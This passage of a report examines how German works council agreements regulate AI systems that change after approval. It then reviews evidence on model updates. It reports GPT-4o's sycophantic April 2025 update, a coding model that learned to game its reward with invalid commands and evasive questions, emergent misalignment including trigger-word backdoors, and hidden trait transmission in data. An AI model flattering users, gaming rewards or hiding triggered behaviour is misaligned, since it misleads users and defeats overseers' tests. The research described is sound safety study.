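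This research is more independent than the studies from the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung. *Exit, Voice, and Solidarity in the Digital Economy* (Doellgast, 2022) lists grants from public research councils in Canada and Norway for the wider project. The research supports the view that employee representatives can limit monitoring even where the technology makes it easy. But the researchers compared countries, not types of agreement, so their results do not show that a standing procedure protects employees better than a list of prohibitions. Doellgast emphasises the law behind the agreements. In an article by Greco (2023), Doellgast calls legal rights crucial for giving workers a say in how employers use technology, and adds that countries can achieve this in different ways.

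Haipeter et al. (2024) credit co-determination at Telekom with "rather important effects" on how the company introduces AI. But they cite both Bargmann's account of Telekom and Doellgast's work, so their assessment rests partly on the same interviews with the works council and the union. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field. Lloyd and Payne (2023), in *Trade unions, digitalisation and country effects*, found few studies on the role of unions in introducing and using digital technology at work, and most of those dealt with engineering and the car industry.

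Thieltges (2020), in *Machine Learning Anwendungen in der betrieblichen Praxis*, analysed 29 agreements on IT from the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's archive, which is not a representative sample. The analysis covers only what the parties wrote. One agreement, from a land transport company, covers a function in Office 365 that suggests documents and contacts. The parties describe it as an aid to personal work and assure employees that only they can see their own suggestions. Thieltges objects that the software still has to evaluate in detail how each person uses it and who is in contact with whom. A reviewer who relied on the stated purpose would probably have approved the function as harmless.

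*Betriebsvereinbarungen zur Digitalisierung* (2024), a guide by the union-linked education provider Arbeit und Leben Hamburg, assesses the older agreements more favourably. It says many of them worked well for years, but works councils now report that reading technical manuals and regulating one system at a time is no longer enough. The guide recommends framework agreements with system profiles, and a review after a period of use because some effects on employees only appear later. This matches Hamburg's experience with its surveys. But the guide gives no figures, so it mainly shows that works councils want a different method.

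### The complaint about delay

Employers often object that co-determination is too slow. Thieltges reports that they have demanded the right to introduce new technology provisionally, before the works council has agreed. Telekom's clause on supplier updates is a narrow version of this idea because it allows provisional use only within the existing rules.

At Procter & Gamble, managers abroad used to say that things did not work in Germany because of the works council. Hübinger blames the company's practice of testing software first in countries without works councils and bringing it to Germany afterwards, when any objection from the council was bound to look like obstruction. Involving the council earlier would reduce this kind of delay without weakening anyone's rights.

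Thieltges adds that managers, too, usually know too little about new technology, and that having to negotiate forces them to study it instead of believing the supplier. This is a fair argument for complex systems with large effects on employees, but a much weaker one for routine updates, where the company learns little from waiting. Telekom's old procedure gave the IT committee six weeks per case, but Bargmann gives no comparable figure for the new procedures at Telekom or the other three employers, so it is impossible to tell how much of the delay the reforms have removed.

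### Earlier agreements in Norway and Britain

Unions tried to regulate computers by agreement long before cloud software. In Norway, the Iron and Metal Workers' Union ran its own research project on planning methods in the early 1970s. Nygaard and Terje Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, call it the country's first major research project that a union conducted without employers. The project helped bring about the Norwegian data agreements, which gave employees a right to information about planned computer systems and allowed them to elect representatives with special responsibility for technology. Like Telekom's works council decades later, the union recognised that a right to be consulted is of little use to people who cannot judge what they are told.

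According to *Bargaining and Participation in Norway*, the country's participation laws and institutions of the 1970s remained in place, but the emphasis moved from democracy as a value in itself towards productivity. This assessment covers employee participation in general and does not single out the data agreements. It does suggest a risk that the meetings and forms of any standing procedure will continue long after the parties have stopped using them for their original purpose.

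In Britain, the Trades Union Congress recommended new technology agreements in 1979. One large union, the General and Municipal Workers' Union, drew up a model with three principles: job security, joint regulation of employment conditions affected by new technology, and the removal of health hazards. The idea spread quickly. Maree (1984) describes a 1982 survey of 225 agreements and 163 completed questionnaires from workplaces. These numbers show how popular the agreements were, but not whether they changed how employers used computers.

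British unions also lacked a legal right to consent like that of German works councils, so their agreements depended on bargaining strength. In *Improving Participation*, Della Rocca examines the view, then common among employers, journalists and researchers, that unions were becoming less effective and industrial relations were in inevitable decline. If a union loses its strength, an employer can ignore a voluntary procedure with few consequences, whereas a German works council can still go to an arbitration board or a court. This is an important reason not to expect the German model to work equally well in countries without such a right.

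### Can the procedure become a formality?

The main criticism of process-based agreements is that the parties may go through the steps without changing anything. Even supporters of these agreements take this seriously. Bargmann warns that co-determination could become an empty formality if works councils do not develop new methods that work in practice. Olaf Schwede of the German Trade Union Confederation says that the unions in Hamburg do not want a "light" version of co-determination in which they approve systems without scrutiny.

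Several promises in the agreements are easy to make but hard to verify. Many clauses on data protection and ergonomics merely refer to laws or technical standards that the employer has to observe anyway. Framework agreements commonly promise to involve the employees concerned, but according to Bargmann this usually amounts to online training and click-by-click instructions. Agreements also repeat the legal duty to delete personal data once the company no longer needs it. Yet Bargmann suspects that companies hardly ever delete data from systems in use, and an employer could neglect this duty even while completing every form correctly.

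In Hamburg, the unions now receive plenty of information, but Callsen wonders how to make co-determination effective again. Under the city's project guidelines, staff representatives also risk spending their time on checklists. In agile projects, where developers deliver many small pieces in quick succession, representatives receive information at the start and can hardly keep up after that.

Research on other kinds of regulation is mixed. Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) argues that American employers responded to vague civil rights laws by creating offices and written rules that demonstrated their attention to the law, while managers remained largely free to carry on as before. A completed system profile could serve the same purpose. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) reports more encouraging results from American states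 that require factories to analyse their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it, without prescribing any particular reduction. Factories subject to these laws reduced their toxic releases more than others did, so a duty to plan can change behaviour even if the law does not fix the result.

The comparison with factories is only partly reassuring for works councils. American factories have to report their toxic releases in pounds, so outsiders can check whether the plans made a difference. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for how closely managers monitor their employees, so if a workplace procedure turns into a formality, it may take years for anyone to notice.

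Defenders of the agreements reply that the old method was often a formality too, since binders full of screenshots seldom changed what employers did. They also argue that a standing procedure involves representatives before the employer buys the software, when they can still influence the choice. Hamburg's unions learned that they have little influence once the city has bought a system, so they now concentrate on the tender requirements. These can do more for employees than a carefully worded clause about a finished product.

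This reply is convincing where someone tests the software or examines how people use it. Hamburg's outside experts can establish that a program is inaccessible, whatever the supplier has promised, and Schaeffler's council got an intranet function switched off. The reply is weaker where the employer's assurance is the only evidence. At Procter & Gamble, the committee clears most changes under the existing agreement. That may well be right for most of the 270 projects a year, but the approvals alone are not evidence of it. To check, the works council would have to compare a sample of the approved systems with their data sheets.

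## How have employers and works councils adapted them to AI?

Some employers and works councils have written a separate agreement on AI, but more have extended their existing IT agreement. According to survey figures in the *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI*, 37 per cent of German companies had an IT agreement that also covered AI in 2025, up from 25 per cent in 2024. The share with rules written specifically for AI rose from 2 per cent to 13 per cent over the same period.

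IBM's German group chose a separate agreement, and Deutsche Telekom mainly built on its existing one. Both are large technology companies whose works councils include people who understand software, so starting was easier for them than for most companies. In about half of the workplaces surveyed, mostly smaller ones in manufacturing, transport and logistics, managers do not regularly involve the works council when they introduce AI.

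### IBM's five risk categories

*KI verstehen, bewerten und begrenzen* (Seibold and Grasy, 2022) describes a framework agreement on AI at IBM's German holding company, which has about 7,000 employees. In 2019 management wanted to introduce an AI program, intended for IBM worldwide, that suggests pay rises to managers for their team members. The talks about a pilot were slow, and the group works council realised that many more AI systems would follow. The two sides then negotiated the framework agreement. It supplements an IT framework agreement that dates from before 2000 and still governs monitoring, access rights and the consent procedure.

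The negotiators began with a workshop where they studied AI together and used role play to understand each other's concerns. The council then based its demands on IBM's own global principles on trust and transparency and on the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which an Italian IBM employee had helped to write. Management could hardly reject these texts. It also had a commercial reason to want a good agreement, because IBM sells AI and wanted to show German customers how to use it with their works councils' consent.

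The agreement has no fixed definition of AI. The employer and the works council decide together whether a system counts as AI, and if they disagree, the council has the last word, according to its chair, Frank Remers. A technical definition would go out of date as methods changed, and the parties might argue about computer science instead of the effects on employees. The label matters little, since they can also apply the risk categories to ordinary software.

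For each planned system, the employer has to answer a structured list of questions. The list follows the requirements of the EU guidelines, such as human oversight, privacy and fairness, and asks what the particular use could mean for employees. The council makes its own assessment from the answers and assigns the system to one of five categories:

- **No risk:** the system does not monitor behaviour or performance. After a review, it goes on a list on the intranet.
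- **Low risk:** for example, only the employee and the employee's manager receive the information. These systems also go on the list.
- **Medium risk:** the parties negotiate detailed rules, either in a short note or in a longer agreement.
- **High risk:** the parties negotiate in the same way.
- **Very high risk:** IBM may not introduce the system. The main example is a program that itself decides on personnel measures, such as transfers.

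These categories work well for updates that change what a system is allowed to do. Suppose a program suggests staff transfers to managers, and an update lets it order them without anyone's approval. The program now belongs in the prohibited category, and nobody needs to understand the algorithm to see that. But if the supplier replaces the model behind the suggestions, the category stays the same, even if the new model recommends quite different people.

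IBM's agreement includes feedback loops that might reveal such a change. Employees can report nonsensical suggestions to the team responsible for the system. They can also turn to their manager, the personnel department, the works council or, in critical cases, an ethics board. If a recommendation is obviously wrong, they have a right to have it corrected.

The team also uses these reports to improve the AI model, so the reports themselves lead to changes. If the team adjusts a model because it undervalues part-time staff, the council's original assessment no longer quite describes the system, and the suggestions may get worse for someone else. Employees can report only the errors they notice, and someone offered a small but plausible pay rise cannot know that last month's model would have suggested a larger one.

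The agreement sets out what IBM must tell employees about systems in each category, so that they can judge the suggestions. Explanations of the riskier systems must be in plain language. The agreement also sets requirements for the quality of data and algorithms. Remers criticises developers who assume that the data are sound and that the algorithm will handle the rest. Employees leave many traces in a company's systems, but these may be wrong or show only part of their work.

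The ethics board consists of AI specialists and senior people from the personnel department, the group works council and the body that represents severely disabled employees. It advises on new systems, mediates in conflicts and monitors whether IBM follows the agreed principles. The works council wanted the employer to send people with enough authority to get things done. The service union ver.di would like to add someone from outside IBM. This seems sensible, because a board of colleagues may find it hard to tell senior management to withdraw an expensive system.

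By November 2022, IBM had introduced no risky AI in Germany, and the ethics board had held only theoretical discussions. The parties had intended to adapt the agreement after a year but saw no reason to do so. Seibold and Grasy can therefore explain how the agreement is meant to work, but not whether management would accept the council's decision to put a system that management wanted into the prohibited category.

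### Telekom's AI manifesto

Telekom's management adopted its first AI guidelines in 2018, largely without the group works council. In October 2022 the two sides agreed on an AI manifesto for the whole group. Under the manifesto, AI may make suggestions on personnel matters, but only people may decide. It also bans software that analyses employees' emotions.

The manifesto supplements the general IT agreement. According to the Bochum model agreement, the parties regard AI as a learning system that can keep changing during use, so they do not think they can settle the rules permanently when they introduce it. A joint body with equal numbers from both sides rates how critical each system is for employees. This rating usually determines whether the IT agreement is enough or the parties have to renegotiate parts of it.

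One such body, the Digi-Board, began at Telekom's service subsidiary and has covered AI since 2020. It meets every four weeks and can approve or reject a system. It can also reconsider its rating of a system already in use. This is more useful for changing AI than a one-off rating, which may become outdated, because both sides can correct the rating at a regular meeting. But somebody still has to notice that the system has changed and put it on the agenda.

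A group of experts from both sides also checks whether AI applications already in use comply with the manifesto. Bargmann reported in September 2025 that the group had checked five. Many more systems go through the IT committee, even if most of them have nothing to do with AI.

### Eightfold: a trial with a break point

Eightfold, a personnel system that Telekom's two sides negotiated over for 20 days, is a harder test of these principles. It compares the requirements of a job or project with people's qualifications, scores each person and recommends the best match. In 2024 Telekom had about 4,000 vacancies. Recruiters needed six working days to draw up a shortlist and about 40 more to choose someone, and applicants might take another job in the meantime. The two sides signed a pilot agreement in early 2024 and updated it that August.

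The most important limit on later changes is a fixed list of criteria. Eightfold may compare only job titles, work experience, education and skills. It also stores data such as age, sex and disability, but may not use them for matching or any prediction. Telekom may use only anonymised data to train the AI. Bargmann argues that these limits prevent the algorithm from spreading to other subjects. He also argues that learning within them steadily improves the matching, which benefits employees and applicants too.

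The first part of this argument is convincing. The rule applies to every version of the model, and an auditor could test it by changing the age in a made-up applicant's record and checking whether the score changes. The second part is too optimistic, because the permitted criteria can reveal the forbidden ones. Long work experience suggests an older applicant, and a gap in it may mean that the applicant was looking after children. Eightfold also predicts skills that applicants leave out of their CVs, and a retrained model may predict different ones. The retrained model could put older people or parents at a disadvantage without using any new criteria.

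The council knows it cannot inspect the algorithm. "We have to put up with working with a black box," says Giovanni Suriano of the IT committee, adding that the algorithm changes constantly. He therefore wants the council to check the system's inputs and outputs more closely and to observe the recruiters at work.

The council has several sources of information for this. Telekom surveys users and shares the results, and both sides review the pilot together. Outside auditors test the model for bias, among other things. Eightfold gives its customers the auditors' report once a year, and the council receives a summary. Eightfold also has warning systems that should detect when the model deviates from its expected behaviour and start fallback measures. But if Eightfold retrains the model a month after an audit, an outside auditor may not examine the new version for another 11 months.

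Bargmann mentions no duty to tell the council before Eightfold retrains or replaces the model. The pilot agreement refers to Telekom's general IT agreement, so the general agreement's rules on changes presumably apply, but these focus on new functions and new uses of data. The council may therefore learn of a new model only from the next audit or review, or from recruiters who notice that the recommendations have changed.

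Under the pilot agreement, the trial does not commit the council to permanent use, and each part of the system has its own time limit. Before regular operation begins, the parties have to evaluate the trial and negotiate again. In principle, the council could then demand that Telekom remove the whole system, but Bargmann doubts that the council could get an arbitration board to order the removal of such an extensive system.

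The break point is more useful as a chance to ask for improvements. One that Suriano has in mind is a report on how often employees express interest in a job or project without being chosen, which could reveal structural problems. Once regular operation begins, the council loses this deadline unless the parties agree on another. For a system that keeps learning, a permission that must be renewed, for instance every two years, would probably offer better protection than a single trial.

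### Update clauses in four templates

Few companies can spend as much time on an agreement as Telekom, and many will start from a template. One is *Betriebsvereinbarung Nutzung von KI-Systemen* (2025), from bayme vbm, the employers' associations of the Bavarian metal and electrical industry. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung*, a 2026 guide by Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues for the industry association Bitkom, recommends what an agreement should cover but leaves much of the wording to the parties. Grasy, who also co-wrote the account of IBM's agreement, proposes texts for the metalworkers' union IG Metall in *Künstliche Intelligenz*. The Bochum model agreement came from a research project with three companies.

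| Template | Which changes matter | Who gives notice, and when | Use in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| bayme vbm | All updates except those that only improve security or stability. Only fundamental changes to matters under co-determination need a new agreement. | The employer, with no deadline | The rollout continues provisionally. |
| Gehrmann and colleagues | Changes that meet criteria set by the parties. Minor ones, such as bug fixes, can be exempt. | The employer, at a time set by the parties | The parties can allow provisional use. |
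| Grasy | All changes, unless the type and extent of the processing of employees' personal data stay the same | The employer, early and with a system profile | No productive use before the council consents, and no deadline for its consent |
| Bochum model agreement | New AI applications, and effects that appear in trials or in use | The employer, before buying an application. A joint commission follows the trial. | New applications start only when both sides have the documents. Trials last up to three months, or six if extended. |

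Suppose a company uses a program that ranks employees who apply for internal vacancies. The supplier replaces the model overnight. The program looks the same and reads the same CVs, but it now ranks people who have changed careers lower.

Under the bayme vbm template, the existing agreement covers updates "in principle". The employer tells the works council about the new model and can simply pass on the supplier's description. If the council thinks the change requires a new agreement, the program keeps running during the dispute. This suits cloud software, but the template does not define a "fundamental" change, and the employer has little reason to resolve the dispute quickly while it can use the new version. The template offers alternatives for the introduction of new systems, including deadlines and an escalation procedure, and a works council could ask for the same for updates.

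Grasy favours the opposite rule: "No productive use of the IT system before the works council consents." This works for upgrades that the company plans itself. But when the vendor updates the software continuously, the employer might have to switch off the ranking program after a change until the council consented. Employers would be reluctant to do this and tempted to classify as many updates as possible as exempt. Telekom's compromise, which allows provisional use within the old limits, is easier to follow for continuously updated software.

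The exemption could also cover the new model. The council could argue that the type of processing has changed because the model now evaluates the CVs differently, but the employer could reply that the model still processes the same data for the same purpose. The council would have a stronger case if the system profile described how the model learns. Grasy wants the profile to cover four phases of an AI system's life, the last of which includes changes the system makes to itself.

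Gehrmann and colleagues advise the parties to agree on criteria for which changes require involving the council again. This is reasonable, since a change that is harmless in a translation program may be serious in a recruitment system, but it leaves negotiators to work out the criteria, which are the most difficult part of the clause. Gehrmann and colleagues do expect the council to be informed of changes to AI systems and to where the company uses them. They say that parties usually agree on regular updates, for example about a tool's progress in training.

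More controversially, the guide also recommends, from the company's point of view, that the council consent to a central platform such as Microsoft's office package as a whole. An AI component that merely supplements the platform would then usually need no separate consent. This would save a great deal of work when the supplier adds a better spelling checker. But the supplier might also add an assistant that can search every email and document a manager is able to open. The manager could ask it who has missed deadlines since January and get an answer in seconds. The old consent would cover the emails and documents, but nobody would have considered this use of them when it was given.

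Grasy also observes that ordinary software keeps gaining AI functions, but concludes that companies should have one procedure for all changes to IT systems instead of a separate one for AI. This seems better for updates because, with two procedures, someone has to notice that a familiar program now contains AI and then move it to the AI procedure.

The bayme vbm template makes this problem worse. It adopts the broad definition of AI in the EU's AI Act and tells employees to check for themselves whether the programs they use fall under it. Employees can hardly know what a supplier's latest update has added to a program they already use. Grasy gives this task to the employer, who can use a checklist of 28 AI functions, and lets the works council decide in a dispute, much as at IBM.

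The Bochum model agreement particularly emphasizes trying systems out. Its commission, made up of two members from each side and the company's data protection officer, can recommend a trial for any system above the lowest risk level. The commentary explains that nobody can fully predict an AI system's results in advance and that the system may change as it learns. A trial is therefore only the first step in the council's involvement. Employees can later report implausible results, which might reveal the new ranking if enough career changers compared their experiences.

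### Which limits should stay fixed?

At IBM, the negotiators argued longest over the category of prohibited AI systems, which management long resisted. The traffic-light scheme by Gehrmann and colleagues has no such category. Green systems need only a notice to the works council, yellow ones need approval from an AI committee, and red ones need approval from the central works council. The Bochum model agreement has a prohibited category, but it contains only systems that EU law already bans. IBM's ban goes further, because the AI Act classifies many systems for recruitment and promotion as high-risk without banning them.

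The argument against fixed bans is that nobody knows what AI will be able to do in five years. A program that would make bad decisions about staff transfers today might one day make fairer ones than a tired manager. Without a ban, the works council would still have protection, since it could refuse consent to each dangerous system.

It is much harder for the council to refuse a system once the company has bought it. The council can also consent more safely in advance to systems it hasn't examined if certain uses are banned. If the technology improves, the parties can change the ban, but the employer has to make the case for the change.

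But a works council cannot impose such a ban alone. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that neither side can force the other to sign a framework agreement on AI. The council has to offer something in return, and employers mostly want speed.

Unions and works councils agree most strongly that people must take the final decisions about employees. The EU's data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, a person has to check whether the system's result is correct and plausible and then make their own decision based on it. Just clicking "confirm" is not enough. The requirement that people decide does not depend on the technology, so it applies equally to a new model.

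In practice, though, people may simply do what the AI recommends. Bargmann asks how often Telekom's recruiters will depart from Eightfold's recommendations, and how they would defend themselves if their own choice turned out badly. Suriano adds that the recruiters currently have to work with both the old and the new systems while management expects the same efficiency as before. This pressure may lead them to accept recommendations without checking them.

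The recruiter's final decision also cannot help applicants whom the system has already filtered out, because they are not on the shortlist. Bargmann expects career changers to be among them, since the system selects people who already match every requirement. An agreement should therefore also give the people who decide enough time and information. The Bochum model agreement obliges the employer to give employees the time and resources to understand an AI system's results. The parties could also record how often recruiters reject a recommendation. If the rejection rate fell sharply after an update, the model might have improved, or the recruiters might have stopped checking.

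Lists of products are less suitable as fixed limits. The bayme vbm template lists permitted and prohibited tools for employees. It allows automatic reply suggestions in Outlook, for example, and bans the public versions of ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Bing Chat. Microsoft had renamed Bing Chat in 2023, so that name was already out of date when the template appeared in July 2025. The list can still serve as simple guidance, and the template lets a designated office add to it. But rules about what people may enter into a program, such as the template's ban on entering business secrets, last longer.

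Such guidance is also useful where the works council has no right of consent. The Hamburg labour court dealt with such a case in January 2024. Gehrmann and colleagues explain that the right may not apply if employees use ChatGPT through a web browser and the employer has no access to the data.

Bans on monitoring have a legal weakness as well. The Federal Labour Court ruled in June 2023 that a works agreement cannot stop a court from considering evidence. An employer that breaks the agreed monitoring rules and finds proof of misconduct may therefore still be able to use that proof in a dismissal case. Gehrmann and colleagues add that the outcome may differ if the employer has also violated data protection law. A rule that stops the system from collecting or keeping the data thus gives a works council more reliable protection than a promise not to use them.

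### Standards above the company

Even a good company agreement binds only the employer. Florian Haggenmiller of ver.di welcomes the AI Act because, without regulation, the strongest forces in companies and society could do as they liked. Suriano's experience supports the case for rules that also bind suppliers. Suriano says Telekom sometimes does not know exactly what it is buying, and has told the council that a demand was technically impossible when the function was available in a different licence package.

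The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk and produce technical documentation, among other things. A works council can then ask the employer for documents that the provider already has to produce. Otherwise each customer would have to negotiate for them separately.

Bargmann warns that when international groups test software abroad first, as Procter & Gamble did, management can say that special rules for Germany are no longer feasible. Telekom has a European works council, but it can only receive information and give advice. Telekom's management sees no need to extend the AI manifesto to the rest of Europe.

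Smaller companies often lack the resources to negotiate their own AI agreement, and many workplaces have no works council. A legal minimum also protects employees in these workplaces.

General standards, including European law, cannot replace company agreements because they cannot take account of local arrangements. Telekom's sites have different guidelines for selecting staff, which the parties wanted to keep. They therefore agreed that Eightfold must not apply these guidelines and that recruiters must apply them afterwards.

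Company agreements can also set limits before the law does. Telekom's manifesto ruled out emotion analysis in 2022. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. Other works councils no longer have to bargain for this limit and can negotiate instead over matters the law leaves open, such as notice of a new model.

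## How do AI systems change after approval?

A duty to announce new models covers only one way an approved AI system can change. The provider can also retrain the model without renaming it, and the deployer can fine-tune it. Either can change the instructions, data sources or tools it uses. Some systems store memories or keep learning while people use them. Sometimes the users or their data change while the system stays the same.

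| Change | Who makes it | New version number? | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | The provider | Not always, because the provider can keep the old name | The provider. Customers know only what it tells them and what they notice in the answers. |
| Fine-tuning on a company's own data | The deployer, or a service it hires | Only if the deployer assigns one | The deployer's technical staff |
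| New instructions, settings, data sources or tools | The provider or the deployer | The product may get one, but the model does not | Whoever controls the part in question |
| Stored memories | The system, while people use it | No | Anyone with access to the stored text |
| Weights that keep learning | The system, under rules the provider sets | There is no natural point at which to assign one | The provider, and only in part |
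| Different users or data | Nobody in particular | No | Mostly the deployer, if someone compares new cases with old ones |

Version names can be a poor guide to how much an AI system has changed. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, built its coding models Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same base model, Kimi K2.5, which comes from another company, Moonshot. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its chat program ChatGPT in about a year without changing the model's name. A register of versions like Schaeffler's would record the change from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5 but miss the updates to GPT-4o.

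### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Providers often update a model by training it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for GPT-4o. The model first learns from a broad set of good answers. It then writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make highly scored answers more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Changing the balance between these signals can change the model's manner without teaching it any new subject.

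On Thursday, 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone on ChatGPT throughout that week would have used the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and then the old one again, all under the same name.

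The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which could favor agreeable answers because people sometimes prefer them.

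OpenAI had tested the update before launch. The update did well on the company's standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules for the model discourage it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

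The user trial was especially poorly suited to finding this fault. It judged the new version partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model that has learned to please people will do well on such ratings. A company would have the same problem if it approved updates to its own chat assistant by asking employees how satisfied they were.

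OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it proactively, and its release notes included too little about the changes. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat faults in behaviour as a reason to stop a launch. Its account is unusually frank, but OpenAI wrote it within days of the withdrawal and gave no figures on how much more sycophantic the model had become.

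Cursor updates Composer much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs its tests and releases the result, as often as every five hours. Schaeffler's IT committee meets about ten times a year, so at that maximum rate Cursor could release about 175 versions between two meetings.

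The method improved the product. In a test with users, the code Composer wrote stayed in their projects 2.28 per cent more often, and they sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. But the model also learned two unwanted habits. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Customers would probably have mistaken these questions for politeness, but Cursor noticed the habit when monitoring showed that the share of answers containing edits was falling, and corrected the reward.

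### Narrow training, wide effects

An ordinary program keeps its functions in separate pieces of code, at least in principle, but a language model uses the same weights for all its tasks. Training that adjusts those weights for one purpose can therefore alter the model's behaviour elsewhere, including behaviour it learned in safety training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that "safety weights" are not separated from the rest.

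The best-known evidence comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose solutions contained security holes, without any comment or explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans and gave violent or illegal advice. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were harmful, compared with 0 per cent for the original model. With the newer GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50 per cent. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

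The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate of 6 per cent on a broader set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Even 6 per cent would be alarming in a program that talks to customers.

Control experiments suggest that the apparent intention behind the training examples matters. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. The model seems to have generalised from whether the examples showed it helping the user or secretly harming them.

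A possible explanation is that the training strengthens a character that the model already contains. The persona study found that misalignment from training on four unrelated subjects shared one pattern in the model's internal activity, which was present before any fine-tuning. When the researchers removed this pattern throughout the training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to 0.0 per cent. When they added it to a model without fine-tuning, the rate rose to as much as 45.4 per cent. This is strong evidence that the pattern helps cause misalignment, although researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so far.

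Reviewers can easily miss the effect. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, so testing them only with such requests would have revealed little wrong. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the user's message, so a reviewer who didn't know the word would have seen a normal model.

An overall score also doesn't show which behaviours have changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment and measured eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase in bad behaviour. For example, if a model behaved badly in 20 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and 60 per cent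 afterwards, the change is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

After training on insecure code, the eight models scored an average of zero on the eight questions that most researchers use, but discrimination shifted by an average of 0.18. For a company that ranks job applicants, that shift would matter most. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

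The models also differed greatly in how easily they changed. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and it had no clear relationship to model size. Qwen3.8-27B's shift may have been small partly because the training method updated only some of its components. A deployer therefore cannot assume that fine-tuning data that was harmless with one model will be harmless with its successor.

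Most companies do not train models on sabotage, and the evidence on ordinary data is more mixed. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no shift. But *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training hundreds of models on harmless data in nine languages changed their safety in different ways, depending on the training and test languages. In one case, an attempt to get round a model's safeguards failed in all three English runs and succeeded in all three runs with another combination of languages. These shifts were largely independent of changes in general ability. A German employer would therefore learn too little about a model's safety from a supplier's English test results, even if the model's German had become excellent.

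Suppose the insurance company fine-tunes its claims assistant on ten years of letters to customers. If some of those letters turned down valid claims for misleading reasons, they would partly resemble the bad-advice datasets that researchers have used to cause misalignment. Real letters might not have the same effect. Betley and colleagues note that most of the datasets are at least partly synthetic, and that in a study using incorrect answers written by people, the misalignment came with a general loss of coherence.

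Inspecting the training data would not always help either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, even though a works council inspecting its training data would have seen only numbers.

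### The same training does not give the same model

Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and data only once. This is a limitation because random choices, such as the order of the training examples, can make repeated runs turn out very differently. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) measured this variation in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*. They trained nine models to recognise made-up answers to questions, using four amounts of training data, and ran each of the 36 setups 59 times, for 2,124 runs in total. They counted a run as failed if the resulting model scored below 0.70 on a scale where guessing gives about 0.50.

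In one setup, most runs scored about 0.97, but 12 of the 59 failed, several of them scoring close to chance. The average was 0.884, though almost none of the 59 models had that score. Across all setups, 27 had an average above the bar, and in 15 of these more than one run in ten failed. Larger models were also affected, with 7 of 59 runs failing in a setup with Qwen3-14B.

A training procedure that works on one dataset can fail on another. One setup did not fail in 59 runs on single questions, but it failed in 20 of 29 after the researchers applied the same procedure to dialogues. Deployers make a similar change whenever they retrain a model on the latest year's records. An employer can truthfully say that the procedure and settings have not changed, but the retrained model may still be unusable.

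A collapsed detector may report no made-up answers, and the people who rely on it may conclude that there are none. Choi and colleagues examined the public documentation of 300 fine-tuned models, and none of it stated how often the training failed. Only the party that runs the training sees the discarded attempts, because the customer is shown just the finished model.

### One model, a different product

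A system can also get worse while its model stays the same. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about the company's programming assistant to three changes outside the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a way to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the program do this again at every later step, until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
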